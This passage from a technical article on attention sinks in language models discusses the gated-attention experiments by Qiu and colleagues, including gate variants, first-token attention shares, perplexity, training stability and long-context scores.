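Attention windows also make the amount of attention on the first token harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found in their study of vision-language models that Gemma-4 reaches its text sink only in its seven or eight full-attention layers. The sink gets 10 to 22% of the attention from the question, a sixth to a third of the share in the other models they measured. Low attention to a sink may therefore mean only that most layers can't reach it, rather than that the model has another way to switch its heads off.

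### A gate after the attention average

The best test of the prediction in large models comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained more than 30 variants of a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, and of smaller models with 1.7 billion. They tried gates on the queries, keys and values, on the result of the attention average, and after the output matrix. The most effective gate acts on the average before it reaches the output matrix:

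$$o_i = W_O\Big(g_i \odot \sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big), \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps every entry of $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A version that takes less compute uses a single number $g_i$ for the whole head. As in Bondarenko and colleagues' design, the gate depends on the current token $i$, so it can be closed at one token and open at the next. When the gate is closed, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever it attends.

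The table shows the larger model after training on 400 billion tokens. The share of attention on the first token is an average over all heads and layers.

| Gate | What the gate can't do | First-token attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| After the average, one number per entry | – | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| After the average, one number per head | – | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| After the average, shared by all heads | Close one head and leave others open | 30.1% | 5.801 |
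| On the value vectors | Respond to the current token | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| After the average, the same for every input | Change from token to token | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| After the average, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | Close | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappears only when a gate can turn off one head at one token and leave it active at others, as the sink did. Each restriction on the gate brings much of the sink back, and a gate that can never close more than halfway leaves the sink nearly unchanged. Few other experiments support the no-op account so directly, because the variants share the same training data and most of the architecture.

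The gate on the value vectors can shrink the first token's value vector, so that attending to this token adds less to a head's output. But the head still has to attend there to do nothing. This variant also reduced the largest activations from an average of 1,053 to 125 while keeping much of the sink. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a sink doesn't require massive activations, as the experiments with rearranged normalisation also suggest.

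Even with the best gate, the first token still receives 4.8% of attention, far more than an even share would be at most positions in a text of 4,096 tokens. A few heads may still attend to it as a way to do nothing, or it may have another use.

Qiu and colleagues released their gated models, which they describe as the first without attention sinks. These are research models, unlike gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developers chose the extra term in the softmax denominator instead of gating.

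### Improvements that don't depend on removing the sink

Gating also made the models better at predicting text, but most of that gain doesn't depend on removing the sink. The best gate lowered perplexity by 0.265. The gate on the value vectors achieved 78% of that improvement and the shared gate achieved 85%, although both left about 30% of the attention on the first token. The gate that couldn't close achieved nearly half of the improvement and left the sink almost intact.

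Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to non-linearity. In ordinary attention, the value and output matrices act as a single matrix of limited rank, the OV circuit. A gate or another non-linear step between them lets the head compute a wider range of functions. A gate after the output matrix can't have this effect, and it barely changed perplexity.

One variant without a gate supports this explanation. Qiu and colleagues rescaled each head's average to a standard length before the output matrix, which lowered perplexity to 5.847, an improvement about two thirds as large as the best gate's. Rescaling should make it harder for a head to write nothing, because a very short value vector from the sink is scaled up to the standard length, so this gain is unlikely to come from easier no-ops. The head could still write nothing if the output matrix mapped that vector to zero.

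The rest of the gain seems to depend on gates that are often nearly closed. The best gate had an average value of 0.116, and the versions with higher averages did worse. That could mean better no-ops help the model, but a gate can also filter out part of a head's output without silencing the whole head. Extra parameters don't explain the gain. Adding 400 million parameters in the MLPs lowered perplexity only to 5.964, while adding 1.6 million for a gate with one number per head lowered it to 5.792.

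Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model trained on a trillion tokens, the ordinary version failed to train at the highest learning rate, while the gated version reached its best perplexity there, 7.078. At a lower rate, the ordinary version reached 7.363 and the gated version 7.101. Qiu and colleagues think the smaller activations may explain the stability, because they cause fewer rounding errors. Bondarenko and colleagues sought the same kind of benefit for BERT, and in both cases it has more to do with the outliers than with the attention pattern.

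Losing the sink might itself help with long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended the context of the 1.7-billion-parameter models to 32,000 tokens by further training. They then used YaRN, a method that adjusts the position encoding, to reach 128,000 without more training. The table gives scores on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts.

| Text length | Ordinary, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
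|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 32,000 tokens | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 128,000 tokens | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before YaRN, the two models score almost the same at 32,000 tokens, so the sink does little harm at lengths the model was trained on. After YaRN, the ordinary model's score at that length falls by more than half, while the gated model's falls by about 7 points. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relies on its sink to balance its attention scores and can't readjust when YaRN changes them. A gate computed directly from the current token's vector doesn't depend on those scores.

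That is plausible, and it fits with the fact that a sink's attention score has to exceed the others by more in a longer text. But the gate also adds non-linearity and shrinks the activations, so the two models differ in more than their sinks. The model with gated value vectors has small activations and still attends heavily to the first token. Extending that model to longer texts in the same way would help show whether the gain comes from removing the sink.
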